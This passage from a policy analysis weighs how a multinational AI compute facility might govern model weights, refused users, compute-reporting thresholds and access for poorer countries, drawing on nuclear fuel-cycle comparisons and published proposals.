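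It could also cause resentment. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. According to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017), some states without nuclear weapons think a market supplied by the nuclear powers and a few close allies distorts that right. Some proposals would give these states a share in running multinational enrichment plants, which would make supply fairer but could spread enrichment know-how.

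These cases show that joint plants can work for decades, but there are too few to show whether guarantees prevent proliferation. Many countries that bought fuel abroad might never have built enrichment plants anyway.

#### Where compute differs

A supplier of reactor fuel or compute can limit what a customer does next by stopping deliveries, because fuel gets used up and compute time can't be saved for later. But model weights don't wear out, and a member that has taken them out of the shared facility can make as many copies as it likes.

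Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a supplier keeps some influence even over a model that runs abroad. This matters to a business, which will lose customers if its model falls behind, but a model that can help somebody make a toxin stays just as dangerous after a better one comes out.

Nuclear inspectors also have material they can measure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the frequency of routine IAEA inspections depends on the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through it. Inspectors could measure chips and chip-hours in much the same way, but nobody can take an inventory of copied weights, because copying leaves the original in place.

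### Who keeps the weights

Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license their models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. At a facility shared by many countries, the choice is among three basic rules.

| Rule | Cost to science | Effect on equality between members | What the facility can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free export | None | Everyone gets a copy, but members with large machines can do more with it | Nothing, once a copy has left |
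| Release after testing | Delay, and no weights from models that fail | Members with expert testers have more influence | Models that it has not released |
| Use only inside | Outside scientists can't examine the model fully | Members depend on the host and the operator | Who uses the model and for what, unless someone steals it |

Free export suits models that pose little danger, such as Apertus, an openly released Swiss language model. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that public and private computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled capacity so that people anywhere could use Apertus free of charge.

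A licence does little to limit how a model is used after release. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers had used Llama to develop a model for military use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites this case in its discussion of open weights.

Testing before release would catch some dangerous models. But Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that tests for dangerous capabilities can't detect failures that nobody has anticipated, and the facility can't recall a model if testers find a new danger later. Members would also have to agree on who does the testing.

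Keeping a model's weights inside the shared facility may hinder research less than it seems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that researchers can test a model's behaviour through a remote connection, without holding its weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but they may not need those of the newest model. Remote access still carries some risk, because a user can collect a model's answers and use them to train another model to imitate it.

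#### Splitting the weights between members

Forethought's proposal would encrypt the weights and give each of nine founding members a part. At least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them, so any four could block a release. Releasing the weights would also need two-thirds of all votes, so the United States could block a release with its 52 per cent.

This arrangement is fairer than leaving the only copy with the host, but it mainly protects stored weights. The weights must be in usable form while the model runs, and current chips can't reliably stop the host from copying them then. Forethought's proposal is conditional on the scheme being technically feasible.

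Members could set different rules for different models, letting teams export small ones freely, testing larger ones first and keeping the few most capable ones inside the facility. They should set these rules before a training run starts, because a team that expects to take its model home will resent a rule made afterwards.

### Users who go elsewhere

Strict rules at a shared facility do less good if its users can easily find another facility with laxer rules. Suppose the operator turns away 20 dangerous projects and 15 of them get computing time elsewhere. The facility has stopped five, but its staff can't observe the other 15. If it had admitted the projects under close supervision, it might have stopped more of them.

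A site with 75,000 H100-equivalents would equal only about 7 per cent of the American total that Epoch AI counted in October 2025, so a customer it refused would have many other places to try. Rules applied through providers also don't cover organisations that own their machines, as Ansari notes.

Harmless users may also leave if reviews are slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that opening a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The model covers only construction delays, but customers of an AI facility will presumably also pay to avoid waiting for access reviews.

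A shared facility's safety record could be misleading. If the facility drove away everyone with something to hide, its record would be excellent even if those people were training dangerous models elsewhere.

Refusing users can still be useful even if they can go elsewhere. Some will find only smaller or more expensive machines, and governments have good reason not to subsidise refused users. The alternatives may not be laxer in every respect, since the American rule on remote access also applies to commercial data centres. Member countries could make refusals harder to evade by applying the facility's rules to their own large national machines. Otherwise, a ministry could run a refused project at home.

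The number of users who would move is unknown. India developed its own supercomputers after the United States refused to supply some, which suggests that refused users do turn to alternatives, but one country's response in the 1980s and 1990s is a poor guide to what a start-up would do today.

### Compute limits that lose their meaning

A reporting threshold is meant to identify powerful models, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^23. The 758 H100s that the American rule allows certain foreign customers could then train it in two weeks instead of 386 days.

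The largest training runs are growing at the same time. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models therefore has to rise, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to fall, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

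Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier ones, the panel would lower the threshold. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which tests to use, and they want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless projects, so the facility would need more reviewers or shorter forms.

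Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that developers could spread large training runs over many sites, which would weaken rules that depend on finding large clusters. Rahman recommends several countermeasures:

- protecting and encouraging whistleblowers
- tracking chips from sale to disposal
- using forensic accounting to find unexplained spending on hardware
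- making registration of a cluster depend on its memory as well as its processing speed

A shared facility could help by exchanging project records with other centres and giving its staff a safe way to report concerns. But most of these measures require national governments to act, since the facility has no authority over machines it does not own.

### A coalition of democracies or access for everyone

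Phillips-Robins and colleagues want most compute to be in democracies, because the countries that host it can tax it, regulate it and decide who uses it. They want the United States to lead a loose coalition of democracies with no formal organisation. Members would do joint safety research and make it easier to invest in one another's data centres. The United States could also give them preferential access to advanced chips.

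Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies with a clear lead in AI would be under less pressure to neglect safety. They also expect authoritarian governments to cause more accidents, because such governments suppress bad news. The data behind their plan are mostly financial. Their financial model covers ten countries and uses largely public figures, though they say that much of the relevant information is proprietary. They base the claim about accidents on expert opinion and cases such as Chernobyl, which make it plausible but don't show how large the difference would be in AI.

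Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues for less reliance on American leadership. It recommends that middle powers pool whatever needs scale but keep control of how they use AI. They could work within US-led initiatives where their interests match those of the US and build independent capacity where they differ.

Neither plan offers much to poor countries with little electricity, capital or technical expertise to contribute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives one argument for including such countries, that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share the benefits. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, whose uses would include providing shared computing for countries without enough of their own. Forethought considers a UN-led project to develop AGI more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely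 to include China. But it thinks such a project would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian states and could stall in the Security Council.

Access alone may not help poorer countries much. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that they would also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that could use the technology, and questions whether a shared AI programme would help them more than other development aid. It also suggests excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, which would be difficult for an organisation open to every country.

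Much of the disagreement is about who may train models, but poorer countries can benefit from AI without training frontier models themselves. A hospital in Malawi that wants help reading X-rays can use a model that has already been trained. A shared facility could let many countries use its models while allowing only a few to train new ones. This would limit the spread of model weights and training skills, but would divide countries into suppliers and customers, as the nuclear fuel market does.
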